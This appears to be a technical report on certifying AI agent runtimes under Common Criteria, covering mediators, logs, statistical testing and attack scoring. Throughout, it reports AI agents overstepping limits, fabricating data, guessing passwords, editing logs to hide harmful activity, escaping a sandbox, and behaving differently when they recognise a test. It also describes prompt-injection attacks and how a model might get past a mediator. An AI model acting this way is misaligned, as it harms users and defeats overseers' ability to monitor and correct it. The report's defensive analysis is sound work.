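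The quota has to count affected files as well as calls. A single call could delete the "Supplier contracts" folder, but the mediator would refuse it because the folder holds 212 files. Each user should also have a daily quota, because a model could otherwise spread its actions over several tasks. In the British incident, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

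### Records and alarms

FAU_GEN.1 requires the product to record the events that the profile lists. These should include every tool call, with its inputs, result and model version. The FAU_STG family protects the stored records. The log must be stored where none of the agent's tools can write, because a model may alter traces of its work. In the British incident, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged the malicious code. If the log fills up, the profile should require the runtime to refuse further calls instead of overwriting old entries.

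The log also has to record what happened without relying on the model's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when it could not.

A log alone doesn't stop a violation in progress. FAU_SAA.1 lets the profile define patterns of events that indicate a violation, and FAU_ARP.1 specifies the response. A sensible rule would suspend the task and notify an administrator after a set number of refused calls, counted over the whole task rather than in a row. Anthropic estimates that its automated check on tool calls would have refused 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the internal model's. If refusals were independent, any three consecutive calls by the internal model would all be refused only about 0.03 percent of the time (0.07³), but 100 calls would include about seven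 refusals.

### Stopping safely

FPT_FLS.1 ("failure with preservation of secure state") covers failures in the TSF. A misbehaving model is outside the TSF, so it does not count as a failure under this component, but a broken mediator does:

> **FPT_FLS.1.1/AGENT** The TSF shall preserve a secure state when the following types of failures occur: *the mediator stops or cannot read its rules; the file server does not report who may read a file; the log cannot store a record.*

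In the office agent's secure state, the runtime refuses every call and holds unfinished changes for the employee to review. This would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents, because the barrier to the internet had never existed and so could not fail. FPT_TST.1, the catalog's self-test component, is a better match. Before each task, the runtime could attempt a forbidden connection and refuse to start if the connection succeeds.

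The agent also needs a dependable way to give up. When Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every rerun within four turns of losing its target. The employee needs one too, since an agent may ignore a typed request to stop. The catalog lets users end their own interactive sessions (FTA_SSL.4), but an agent's task may continue after its user has logged out. An extended component could cover this:

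> **FTA_END_EXT.1.1** The TSF shall end a task and withdraw its permissions when the user activates the stop control, the model requests an end, or the task reaches a quota.

A laboratory can test this with a script that requests an end and then attempts another call. The same test would have exposed the broken command in the Opus 4.6 exercise.

### Harm that stays within the limits

The table applies these requirements to the office agent when the supplier has not confirmed a date.

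| What the model does | What limits it | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the "Supplier contracts" folder | Task permissions, file quota | None in this task. In a cleanup task, up to ten files, which rollback can restore |
| Logs in to the supplier's order system with a password it found | List of approved services | None, unless an administrator has approved that system for the task |
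| Sends the team one false update after another | Message quota | Five messages |
| Rewrites its notes to hide a failed edit | Protected log | Colleagues may rely on the notes until someone checks the log |
| Continues after the mediator loses access to its rules | Safe state | An unfinished task |
| Puts an invented date in the project plan | Nothing | The team plans around the wrong date |

The last row describes a realistic case. In some of Mythos 5's training tasks on simulated websites, a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. The model sometimes fabricated data or guessed passwords instead, and justified this on the grounds that the website was not real. Such behavior appeared in about one in 4,000 of its training episodes.

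A profile could require the runtime to check that any date the agent enters appears in a message it has read. That would catch most invented dates, but not a small error in a spreadsheet formula or a misleading summary of a contract. For work like this, the company has to rely on people checking the output or on the model being trustworthy.

### Consequences and intentions

The case for certifying an agent's limits rather than its intentions is that evaluators can test a limit with a script, without understanding the model. AISI (2026) similarly requires its own test environments to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

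A model's intentions are much harder to establish. Anthropic had the full transcripts, the models' reasoning and tools for examining their internal activity, and still reversed its judgment within about six weeks. In September, it acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on their own statements. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. An outside laboratory with less access and only a few weeks is unlikely to do better.

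However, a limit protects only against what its author thought to forbid, and the British institute had deliberately permitted internet access. A capable model may find flaws in the limits. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment in July through a previously unknown vulnerability. A certificate can therefore show only that the limits withstood attacks of a stated strength. Limits also do not stop a model from doing harm through permitted actions, so buyers have reason to want some evidence about the model as well.

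### Alignment evidence as an assurance requirement

CC already has a place for evidence about how a developer works. The ALC class of assurance requirements covers the product's life cycle, including development tools and the handling of flaws. An extended component for the model could read:

> **ALC_MBE_EXT.1.1D** The developer shall provide a report on harmful actions the model took in tests without an attacker.
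>
> **ALC_MBE_EXT.1.1C** The report shall state the model version, the tasks, the number of runs, all results, and how often the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested.
>
> **ALC_MBE_EXT.1.2C** The report shall describe training and release decisions that the model's developer has reason to think made such actions more likely.
>
> **ALC_MBE_EXT.1.1E** The evaluator shall confirm that the report contains this information and covers the model version the runtime uses.

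The evaluator would check that the report is complete, not that the model is safe. The third element would have been informative for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls removing the exercises a mistake. In a later test that scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst), the released model averaged about 4.1, and a comparison version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8.

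A runtime vendor that rents its model would depend on what the model's provider publishes. Some providers already publish a good deal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's reasons, claim by claim, for considering severe undiscovered misalignment unlikely. Outside checks are less developed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing.

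Even complete and honestly reported evidence can fail to reveal a model's misbehavior. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehavior this severe. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behavior of Mythos Preview, an earlier model, also emerged only later, when staff used it under monitoring. The report should therefore include incidents from actual use.

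### When the model recognizes a test

A model may behave differently if something in a test reveals that it is one, and this can distort the results in either direction.

A model that suspects its alignment is being tested may behave better than usual. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2 percent of runs, while Anthropic's newer models mentioned it much more often and attacked much less. The researchers cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognizing such tests. Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem, because a model can evidently recognize a test without mentioning it. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time, though the question may have prompted some of those answers.

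A model that believes its environment is fake may behave worse. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. In Anthropic's hacking simulations, models also took severely harmful actions only after concluding that at least part of the situation was fake. This is only partly reassuring, because Mythos 5 reached the same conclusion while on the real internet.

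Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behavior deserves less weight, because a model that recognized the test could behave well and still be unsafe in use. An assurance requirement based on such tests could reasonably disqualify a model, but a vendor should not be able to relax the task permissions, quotas or any other limit in the mediator because of a clean report.

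## Testing a product whose behavior varies

An evaluator who sends a forbidden tool call to the office agent's mediator knows what should happen and can expect the same result each time. But if the evaluator sends the agent an email with hidden instructions, the model may ignore them nine times and follow them on the tenth. Common Criteria has detailed rules for testing the mediator but very few that suit the model.

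### Why the standard expects repeatable results

The current edition of the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022) requires a test plan detailed enough for someone else to reproduce each test. Every test needs an unambiguous expected result, and the actual result must match it. The rules for penetration tests are similar. Details such as a time stamp may differ from the expected result, but "the overall result should be identical".

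The development requirements supply the list of things to test. In the functional specification (ADV_FSP), the vendor describes each interface of the TSF, and the evaluators compare the tests with that description. The strictest coverage requirement, ATE_COV.3, calls for a test of every input value that should produce distinctly different behavior. For a length field, testing zero, the maximum and a few typical values is enough. Nobody can list such values for the emails a model might read. Patel adds that researchers discover the typical failures of machine-learning components after the fact, whereas a specification must name them in advance. Nielson's ICCC conference abstract accordingly names the development (ADV) and test (ATE) classes as those language models strain most.

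Most of an agent runtime is ordinary software and meets the standard's expectations. The mediator, the labels on data, the quotas, the log and the rollback function all give the same result for the same input and stored state. The model can give different results under those conditions, as can a second model that filters the first one's input.

CC evaluations already deal with chance in some cases, such as an attacker guessing an access code. The CEM gives an example in which codes have at least four digits, no digit may repeat and simple sequences are forbidden, which leaves 5,026 possible four-digit codes. At 60 guesses an hour, an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. The evaluator can calculate this from the design without running any tests. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how often the model will follow a hidden instruction, so a laboratory has to estimate the rate from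 repeated runs.

### A statistical test activity

Part 4 of the standard gives profile authors a framework for prescribing their own evaluation activities. An activity for the model could have six steps:

1. Define the harmful outcomes as specific tool calls, so that the log decides whether a run failed.
2. Describe the range of tasks the agent is meant for, and draw a new task at random for each run.
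3. Fix the model version, the settings, the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before the test begins.
4. Restore the same conversation, memory and files before every run.
5. Count the harmful calls that the model requests separately from those that the runtime carries out.
6. Report every run, including those with an unclear outcome.

Several of these steps follow AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a June draft from an association of antivirus companies and testers. AMTSO recommends reporting the distribution of outcomes instead of a single pass or fail. It also credits a product with stopping an attack only if the product intervened, not if the model refused by itself. To check this, testers first confirm that the attack works with the protection switched off.

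The two counts in step 5 need different treatment. If the runtime carries out even one forbidden call, the mediator has a defect and the product fails, however many other runs were clean. The number of harmful calls the model requests is only an estimate of its behavior, and more runs make that estimate better.

The five runs per task that the Princeton University researchers used are enough to expose their inconsistent airline agent, but not to rule out rare failures. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

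(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

If a product has no failures in n runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time. For five runs without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45 percent.

The Princeton researchers expect that autonomous work in critical infrastructure will need reliability between 99.9 and 99.999 percent. The table uses these two figures as limits on harmful actions by an agent that performs 1,000 tasks a day.

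| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed | Expected failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | One a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | One every 100 days |

If each run costs 50 cents, the smaller test would cost about $1,500 and the larger one about $150,000. A laboratory can therefore rule out frequent misbehavior cheaply, but an agent that passes the smaller test could still do something harmful every day.

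A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good products. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the first target, yet it would fail the 2,995-run test about 26 percent of the time. A test of about 4,740 runs that allows one failure gives the same confidence and reduces that risk to about 8 percent. The vendor must not be able to repeat a failed test until the product passes. A model exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, so it has about a 51 percent chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

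Drawing a new task for each run matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in a hundred and never on the others. A laboratory that ran 30 tasks 100 times each would have 3,000 runs, but a 74 percent chance (0.99³⁰) of including none of the tasks the agent fails. In that case, it would report a failure rate below 0.1 percent for an agent whose true rate is 1 percent. The Princeton researchers note that, of two equally accurate models, one can fail on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks each time.

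The bound holds only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way in use, which is doubtful if it can distinguish tests from real use. The result therefore belongs in the model behavior report that ALC_MBE_EXT would require, where readers can see the tasks and the date. ISO's draft standard on statistical methods, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, might eventually supply an agreed procedure.

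### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The 3/n bound assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs. An attacker has every reason to send something different.

Suppose a laboratory tests 2,995 emails with planted instructions and all of them fail. It can conclude that emails drawn from the same collection succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who finds a wording that works half the time will keep using it, so the company will face a success rate of 50 percent. Running more tests with the original collection would not have revealed that wording.

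Attackers can also succeed through persistence alone, as the Gray Swan competition showed. If each email independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who sends 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

For T.INJECTION, evaluators therefore need to know how much effort it takes a capable person to find a working attack. CC already has a measure of effort.

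### Scoring an attack

Attack potential is the sum of points for five factors. The evaluators list the possible attacks, estimate each one's attack potential, and test the attacks whose success is in doubt. They then compare the score of every successful attack with the level of vulnerability analysis claimed for the product.

The table gives the scale and applies it to the supplier's hidden lines. In the scenario, the runtime has no flow rules, and an attacker adapts a published injection and sends 50 emails a day. The model follows the injection in one of every 200 emails, roughly the rate of the most resistant model in the competition, so the attacker succeeds after four days on average.

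| Factor | Scale | Injection scenario | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months | Four days | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | Unlimited, because anyone can write to the mailbox | 0 |
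| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | An ordinary email account | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **4** |

The total determines which levels the product can still pass:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
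| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All |

The hidden lines score 4 points, so the product would fail at every level, including AVA_VAN.2, which EAL2 requires. By comparison, an attacker would need almost three years on average to guess past the router's lock, which scores 19 points for time alone.

A fivefold improvement in the model, so that it obeyed only one email in 1,000, would not change the verdict, because the attack would take 20 days and score 7. If the evaluators also thought that so many odd emails might attract attention, they could rate the window of opportunity as moderate. That would bring the total to 11 and let the product pass at EAL2, so their judgment about the mailbox would affect the result more than the improvement in the model.

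An attack with a success rate of 1 in 200 is likely to succeed eventually if the attacker can keep sending emails, so converting the rate into elapsed time is more accurate than treating a success as luck. The vendor might still object that it is luck, and the Common Criteria Maintenance Board does leave "unlikely chance occurrences" out of the basic scoring model, although evaluators may cite them to justify a different rating.

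A runtime that enforces FDP_IFF.1/AGENT would stop this attack whatever the model did. The evaluators would then have to look for a mistake in the mediator or its labels and score the effort needed to exploit it.

### Mistakes and models do not fit the scale

An employee who tells the agent to delete the wrong folder needs no special expertise, inside knowledge or equipment, and takes less than a day. The mistake therefore scores zero for attack potential, which would fail any product that lets users delete files. That result makes no sense because the score measures how hard an attack is for someone who wants to carry it out. The employee doesn't want to delete the wrong folder, and how easy a mistake is to make is a poor guide to how often people make it. For T.USER_ERROR, evaluators should test whether rollback and confirmation work. They should score only deliberate attacks on those functions,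 such as an outsider's attempt to erase the saved copies.

The model is a harder case because it may look for gaps. Suppose the mediator has a flaw that an outside expert could find in a month with restricted design documents. That attack scores 13 (6 for expertise, 4 for time and 3 for knowledge), which a product may tolerate at EAL2. If a model with the same expertise and documents finds the flaw overnight, the score is 9, and the product fails.

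Even a score of 9 may be too high, because the points reflect what an attacker has to acquire. A capable model already has the expertise, and the runtime supplies the access and the tools, so an evaluator could reasonably give zero for all three. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, no run involved more than 34 hours of active work, which is worth one point for elapsed time. Motivation, which the CEM treats as part of attack potential, is also hard to assess, because a model that fails at random has none.

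A better test for T.MISALIGNED would give a strong model the agent's own tools and permissions and a fixed number of hours to get forbidden calls past the mediator. The laboratory would report the model, the time and the result without converting them into points. This would cover deliberate attempts, while the statistical activity covers unprompted ones.

### A scoring standard for AI is still a draft

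The Common Criteria Maintenance Board acknowledges that its point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjustment for particular technologies. The smartcard industry has had its own tables for years. ISO/IEC 25959 would provide tables for deep learning, the technology behind image recognition and language models.

The project started with images, and its proposal, *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*, published by the British Standards Institution, lists face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance as the main uses. One reason for the project is how much research evaluators have to search. Between 2022 and 2024, about 2,750 papers had "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow". A suitable table would let evaluators skip attacks that need more effort than the product is claimed to resist.

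The proposal would restate the five factors in AI research terms, such as computing time, the number of queries to the model, and whether the attacker can see the model's internals. For a low-risk product, evaluators would concentrate on attackers who know little about the model. For an automated cashier, they would try physical tricks, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. For a self-driving car, they would assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its training data.

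The editors have since widened their interests. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the abstract of an October talk by the project editor, describes work on realistic attack scenarios and announces a focus on threats to language models and "the emerging landscape of agentic AI". Eight national standards bodies supported the project. A later project may test the scores on a model product.

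In June 2026, ISO still described the standard's scope as a table for image recognition and listed it at stage 20.60, the close of comments on a working draft. The Serbian standards body (ISS) dates that stage to February 25, 2026, on its page *Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology*. The standard must still pass the committee, enquiry and approval stages, so an agent profile cannot count on it being ready soon.

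When it arrives, it will probably help most with T.INJECTION. The number of queries, for example, translates directly into the number of emails an attacker has to send. Neither the proposal nor the abstract covers honest mistakes or a model as the attacker.

### What ordinary Common Criteria tests miss

The mediator suits CC testing much better than the model does, but the tests have known gaps even for conventional products.

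In vulnerability analysis at the lower levels, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, work out which might apply, and test whether an attacker with basic attack potential could exploit them. Patel points out that this search depends on knowing the components' names. If a device contains an outdated encryption library that nobody has listed, the evaluators will not look up its flaws. AVA_VAN.2 now requires a list of third-party components, and an agent profile should specify that this list includes the model version, every add-on tool and the software that interprets tool calls.

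At EAL2, only attacks that a basic attacker could carry out can fail the product. If evaluators find a harder attack, one that scores 10 or more, they record it as a "residual vulnerability" in the confidential evaluation technical report, and the product still passes.

Test coverage may also be lower than buyers assume. At EAL2, the vendor must show which interfaces its tests cover but does not have to test them all. The evaluators should run more of their own tests where coverage is poor, but they also test only a sample. In a mediator, an untested interface could let a scheduled task avoid the rules. The profile should therefore add ATE_COV.2, which requires the vendor to test every interface of the TSF.

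Prescribed tests usually check one requirement at a time. In Patel's example, evaluators test how a device resumes an encrypted session and how it handles revoked certificates, but no test combines the two. Tests of the office agent could similarly miss a problem in how rollback and labels interact. Suppose the runtime labels the project plan untrusted because the plan contains text from the supplier. If an employee restores last week's version and the runtime does not restore the label, the agent will treat the supplier's text as trusted, even though separate tests of rollback and labels would both pass.

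A profile can prescribe tests of combinations of functions. For example, eight functions (labels, flow rules, task permissions, quotas, rollback, confirmation, logging and the stop control) form 28 pairs. Testing every pair is manageable, but it would not reveal problems that arise only when three functions interact.

Some failures are hard to cause on the product that customers receive. To see whether a device shuts down when its self-test fails, evaluators often need a special build from the vendor, so they test something slightly different from what ships. With the office agent, evaluators can fill the log's disk or disconnect the file server from outside, but they may not be able to make the mediator crash at a chosen moment. Patel recommends that vendors provide a supported way to trigger such failures. In an agent, the model must not have access to this mechanism.

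Replacing the model with a script raises the same concern. Attackers could exploit a hidden test mode built for this purpose. A runtime that uses a remotely hosted model already sends text to an outside server and receives tool calls in return, so evaluators can test the shipping build unchanged by pointing it to their own server, which returns scripted calls. A product with a built-in model would probably need a special build.

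### One module for each threat

The mediator needs deeper testing than the login page, but testing everything that deeply would be expensive. Multi-assurance evaluation allows the depth to vary. As CCMB defines it, each component of a PP-Configuration (an approved combination of profiles and PP-Modules) has its own set of assurance requirements.

The makers of security chips already have such a system. *Security IC Platform Multi-assurance PP-Configurations* (2025), by Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, adds modules to the industry's base profile for chips. The modules cover authentication, secure loading of data, access control by memory address, and limits on the chip's test features. According to Eurosmart (2026), the trade association that issued both documents, these functions are within the scope of the base profile, but the modules require them to be evaluated at a strictly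 higher level. That level includes ADV_SPM.1, which requires a formal mathematical model of the security policy. Germany's BSI certified the configurations, and sec-certs' *Security IC Platform Multi-assurance PP-Configurations* (2026) lists them as active since February 25, 2026.

An agent profile could have the same structure. The base profile would list all three threats, so a vendor could not avoid one by leaving out its module. Each module would add stronger requirements against one threat, together with the evidence that suits it.

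| Part | Main functions | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Base profile | Login, encryption, log, basic mediator rules, simple undo | EAL2 with ATE_COV.2 |
| T.INJECTION module | Labels and flow rules | AVA_VAN.3, including source code review |
| T.USER_ERROR module | Restrictive defaults, full rollback, confirmation prompts | EAL2 with ATE_COV.3 |
| T.MISALIGNED module | Task permissions, quotas, protected log, stop control | AVA_VAN.4, and ALC_MBE_EXT with the statistical test |

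AVA_VAN.3 requires the product to withstand attacks rated up to 13 points, such as two months of work by an expert with public information and ordinary equipment. That is a reasonable standard for salary data in a mailbox that anyone can send mail to. Protecting against user error doesn't require assuming a stronger attacker, but it does require thorough functional tests, because users will eventually use every option of a rollback function.

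The choice of AVA_VAN.4 for the model is less certain because the scale fits models badly. The main benefit of this level is that evaluators examine all the design evidence according to a plan set in advance, whereas at lower levels they mostly follow up whatever looks suspicious. Since all the modules rely on the same mediator, a vendor that claims every module would have to bring the mediator up to AVA_VAN.4, so the savings would come from the rest of the runtime.

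The chip configurations are an imperfect precedent. They are at EAL4 with additions, so their step up from the base profile is probably much smaller than the one proposed here. They were also based on long experience with one well-understood type of product.

CCMB's corrections also require evaluators to check that a module's assurance requirements do not undermine the security of assets it shares with its base. In an agent, nearly all assets are shared. The rollback function, for example, would keep 30 days of old copies of the salary file. If evaluators examined the flow rules in depth but the storage for these copies only lightly, an attacker would target the copies. The profile should therefore require every request to read or restore a copy to pass through the mediator, under the same rules as the original file.

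## Keeping a certificate valid when the model changes

Suppose the office agent passes its evaluation, and a month later someone finds a way past the mediator. The vendor releases a patch within days, but the certificate still covers only the old version, because that is the only one the evaluators tested. As Patel describes, customers can either install the patch and give up the certified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw.

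Neither choice is entirely safe. As ISO/IEC's *1st DTS 9569 Patch Management* (2022) points out, a patch can introduce new defects, and nobody independent has checked it. If attackers are already using the flaw, patching is still almost always the better choice, but a customer whose contract requires a certified version may not be free to install the patch. This choice also arises more often now. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight* (2026) describes a "patch wave", an unprecedented volume of vulnerabilities and security updates driven increasingly by AI.

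A product can also leave its certified state without a new version. For example, Patel describes an administrator who enables an old encryption option for one outdated client, or who changes a setting while troubleshooting and never changes it back. Each decision is reasonable, and no warning appears when the configuration stops matching the certificate. This is called configuration drift, and Patel notes that nobody is responsible for watching for it.

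### What 25 maintenance updates contained

Common Criteria has long handled small changes through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor describes the change in an impact analysis report, and if the certification body agrees that the change is minor, it publishes a short maintenance report instead of requiring a new evaluation.

Janovsky and colleagues examined how vendors use this procedure when a flaw appears. They looked for products with a vulnerability that became public after certification and before a maintenance update, and read the 25 updates they found. Three kinds of case troubled them:

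- One update changed only the manual, to make sure that a vulnerable feature, off by default, stayed off. The flaw apparently remained in the product.
- Another fixed already public flaws only three years after certification.
- Several updates placed the vulnerability outside the evaluated boundary. The reasoning was in the impact analysis reports, which are confidential.

The researchers do not report how many of the 25 updates were sound, so these cases show what the procedure permits but not how often vendors misuse it. The confidential reasoning is probably the most serious problem for an agent, because if a vendor declared a new injection attack out of scope, customers could not check the argument.

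Vendors also rarely seem to give up a certificate because of a flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, which suggests they were withdrawn early. Only two of them covered a product with a known vulnerability.

### Evaluations take months and models change in weeks

An evaluation takes months to years. After Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic released five new versions in about a year (4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5), or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, if an evaluation of the office agent took nine months, the agent's model would be about four versions old when the certificate arrived. If the certificate were valid for two years, about ten more versions would come out before it expired.

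Staying with the old certified model is not a good solution. Newer models have often resisted planted instructions better, so a company that kept the old one could be less safe. The provider of a hosted model can also withdraw it.

Other parts of the agent change besides the model. The vendor may reword the standing instructions. An administrator may connect a new service or install an add-on, and the add-on's developer may later rewrite the tool's description. The agent's memory changes every day. If the model is hosted, its provider can also adjust filters or settings on its own servers, and the runtime's vendor may not find out.

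Patel also points out that the vendor of a cloud product runs the only copy and updates it continuously, so the customer has no separate configuration to reach or preserve. A hosted office agent would have the same problem.

### Maintenance under the European rules

The EUCC, the European Union's scheme, has the most detailed public rules on keeping a certificate valid. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) normally limits a certificate to five years and requires the vendor to ensure that every product sold under it is "strictly identical" to the certified one.

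When the product changes, the certification body decides whether the change is minor or major. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. It lists fixing an exploitable vulnerability as an example. Many minor changes can also add up to a major one. A minor change needs only a maintenance report, while a major one needs a re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results that still apply.

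Both definitions cover changes to the product's environment as well as to the product. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the procedure by classifying a hosted model as part of the environment. However, replacing the model would probably count as a minor change if none of the certified claims depended on it.

Vendors can include a patch procedure in the original certification. The laboratory then checks the update mechanism in advance, and later patches follow one of three routes, each with a deadline of five working days:

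- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If the patch is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor sends it to the laboratory for review, and the certification body can issue an updated certificate.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor may release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

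The third route would largely solve the problem of the flaw in the mediator. But a major change that fixes a less serious, previously unknown flaw has to go through the ordinary review, so customers who insist on the certified version may wait longer for it than for a critical fix.

The vendor must also monitor vulnerability reports, including those for known dependencies, and analyze whether each vulnerability affects the certificate. If attackers of the strength covered by the certificate could exploit a flaw that the vendor cannot fix, the certification body must withdraw the certificate. This rule is a strong reason to keep the model outside the TOE security functionality (TSF). If the certificate covered resistance to planted instructions, the certification body would have to withdraw it over one basic attack that the vendor could not fix.

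A product may also stay the same while attacks improve. The vendor can then request a re-assessment, in which the same laboratory mainly repeats the vulnerability analysis. This would suit an unchanged mediator after researchers publish a new way to make it apply the wrong labels.

Enforcement is weaker than the rules. The certification body can suspend a certificate for up to 42 days, or up to a year with the national authority's approval, and the vendor must then tell its customers. National authorities must check at least 4 percent of certificates each year. They are supposed to select by risk, but if they chose at random at the minimum rate, a five-year certificate would have about an 18 percent chance of being checked before it expired (1 − 0.96⁵).

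### Evaluating the patch process in advance

In November 2023, ISO/IEC (2023) published TS 9569, an extension to Common Criteria for patch management. It adds an assurance requirement, ALC_PAM.1. During the first evaluation, evaluators examine how the vendor will develop, test and release patches, but they do not test the patched product.

Under the 2022 draft, the vendor must write down its criteria for releasing a patch, the tests each patch must pass and how users learn of it. For every patch, the vendor produces a security relevance report listing each flaw, the related change and its effect on security. The vendor also updates the evaluation evidence each time, so that a re-evaluation can start at once. Evaluators look for proof that the vendor follows its procedure, but for a new product the vendor may use records from a similar product or a dry run.

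The draft lets each scheme decide what a vendor gains from this. A scheme could offer a fast track for patches that contain only security fixes, or accept such patches by default. The draft notes that most vendors combine security fixes with other changes, so the fast track may help less than it seems to.

There is little public evidence on how well TS 9569 works. Combitech (2025), the Swedish certification body, began recommending it as a source of patch requirements in December 2025. A certifier from the German agency BSI and the head of the laboratory secuvera were due to describe their first experience with it on October 1, 2026. ICCC's *Using the ISO 9569 Patch Management Methodology in Practice* (2026), the abstract for their talk, says it will cover "unexpected lessons" and whether the method fits real situations, but gives no results. The ICCC program also lists an NXP talk on moving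 from "Certify before Patching" to managing risk over a product's life, so the chip industry evidently sees the same problem.

### A change rule for the office agent

The draft of TS 9569 gives an example with two categories of patch. The vendor's own staff test changes that leave the design evidence for the security functions valid, and any other change triggers a re-evaluation. An agent needs a category between these two, for changes that may alter what the model does without touching the mediator. The rule could read:

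1. If a change affects the mediator, the labels or any other part of the TSF, the laboratory re-evaluates the affected parts.
2. If a change leaves the TSF alone but could alter the model's behavior, the vendor repeats the statistical tests and updates the model behavior report, and the laboratory checks the report.
3. If a change does neither, the vendor records it and the certificate stays intact.

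The table applies the rule to the office agent and compares it with a profile that makes the model's behavior part of the TSF.

| Change | Model untrusted, mediator evaluated | Model's behavior in the TSF |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in the manual | Certificate intact | Certificate intact |
| The company replaces its file server with another of a type the evaluation covered | Certificate intact | Certificate intact |
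| The vendor rewords the standing instructions | Repeat the statistical tests | Re-evaluation |
| The vendor switches to a new model version | Repeat the statistical tests and the attack on the mediator | Re-evaluation |
| The vendor adds a calendar tool under existing rules | Repeat the statistical tests and script every forbidden call to the new tool | Re-evaluation |
| The vendor adds a tool that pays invoices, with new rules | Re-evaluation | Re-evaluation |
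| The vendor fixes a flaw in the mediator | Re-evaluation, after release if the flaw is critical | Re-evaluation, after release if the flaw is critical |

A new model version needs the second test because the model is also a threat agent. A mediator that withstood the previous model for a fixed number of hours may not withstand a more capable one, even though the mediator's code is unchanged. If the new model gets a forbidden call through, the vendor must handle this as a vulnerability in the mediator.

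If a new model fails only the statistical tests, the certificate stays valid for the old model, and the vendor should not ship the new one as part of the certified configuration. The behavior report should also list failed candidates, so that a vendor cannot keep rewording the standing instructions until a version happens to pass.

Under the EUCC, a profile could try to have model updates that pass the tests accepted as minor changes agreed in advance, but no certification body has ruled on this. The profile should also limit how many such changes can accumulate, perhaps by requiring re-evaluation after a year or after five new tools, because tools that are harmless alone can cause a leak together.

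Repeating the $1,500 statistical test for five model updates a year would cost $7,500 plus the laboratory's time. If the model's behavior were in the TSF, each update would instead need a re-evaluation. Five re-evaluations at an assumed $100,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, and the next model might arrive before the laboratory had finished evaluating the last one.

A certificate that merely assumes the model behaves well would be the easiest to maintain. Model updates would not affect it, because evaluators would never have tested that assumption.

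### Certifying the release process

Patel suggests that for software that changes constantly, schemes might certify the process that produces each build and examine only a sample of the builds. For the office agent, the laboratory would evaluate the vendor's release system once. That system would have to run the mediator scripts and the statistical tests on every candidate build, block any that failed, and keep records that the vendor's developers could not alter.

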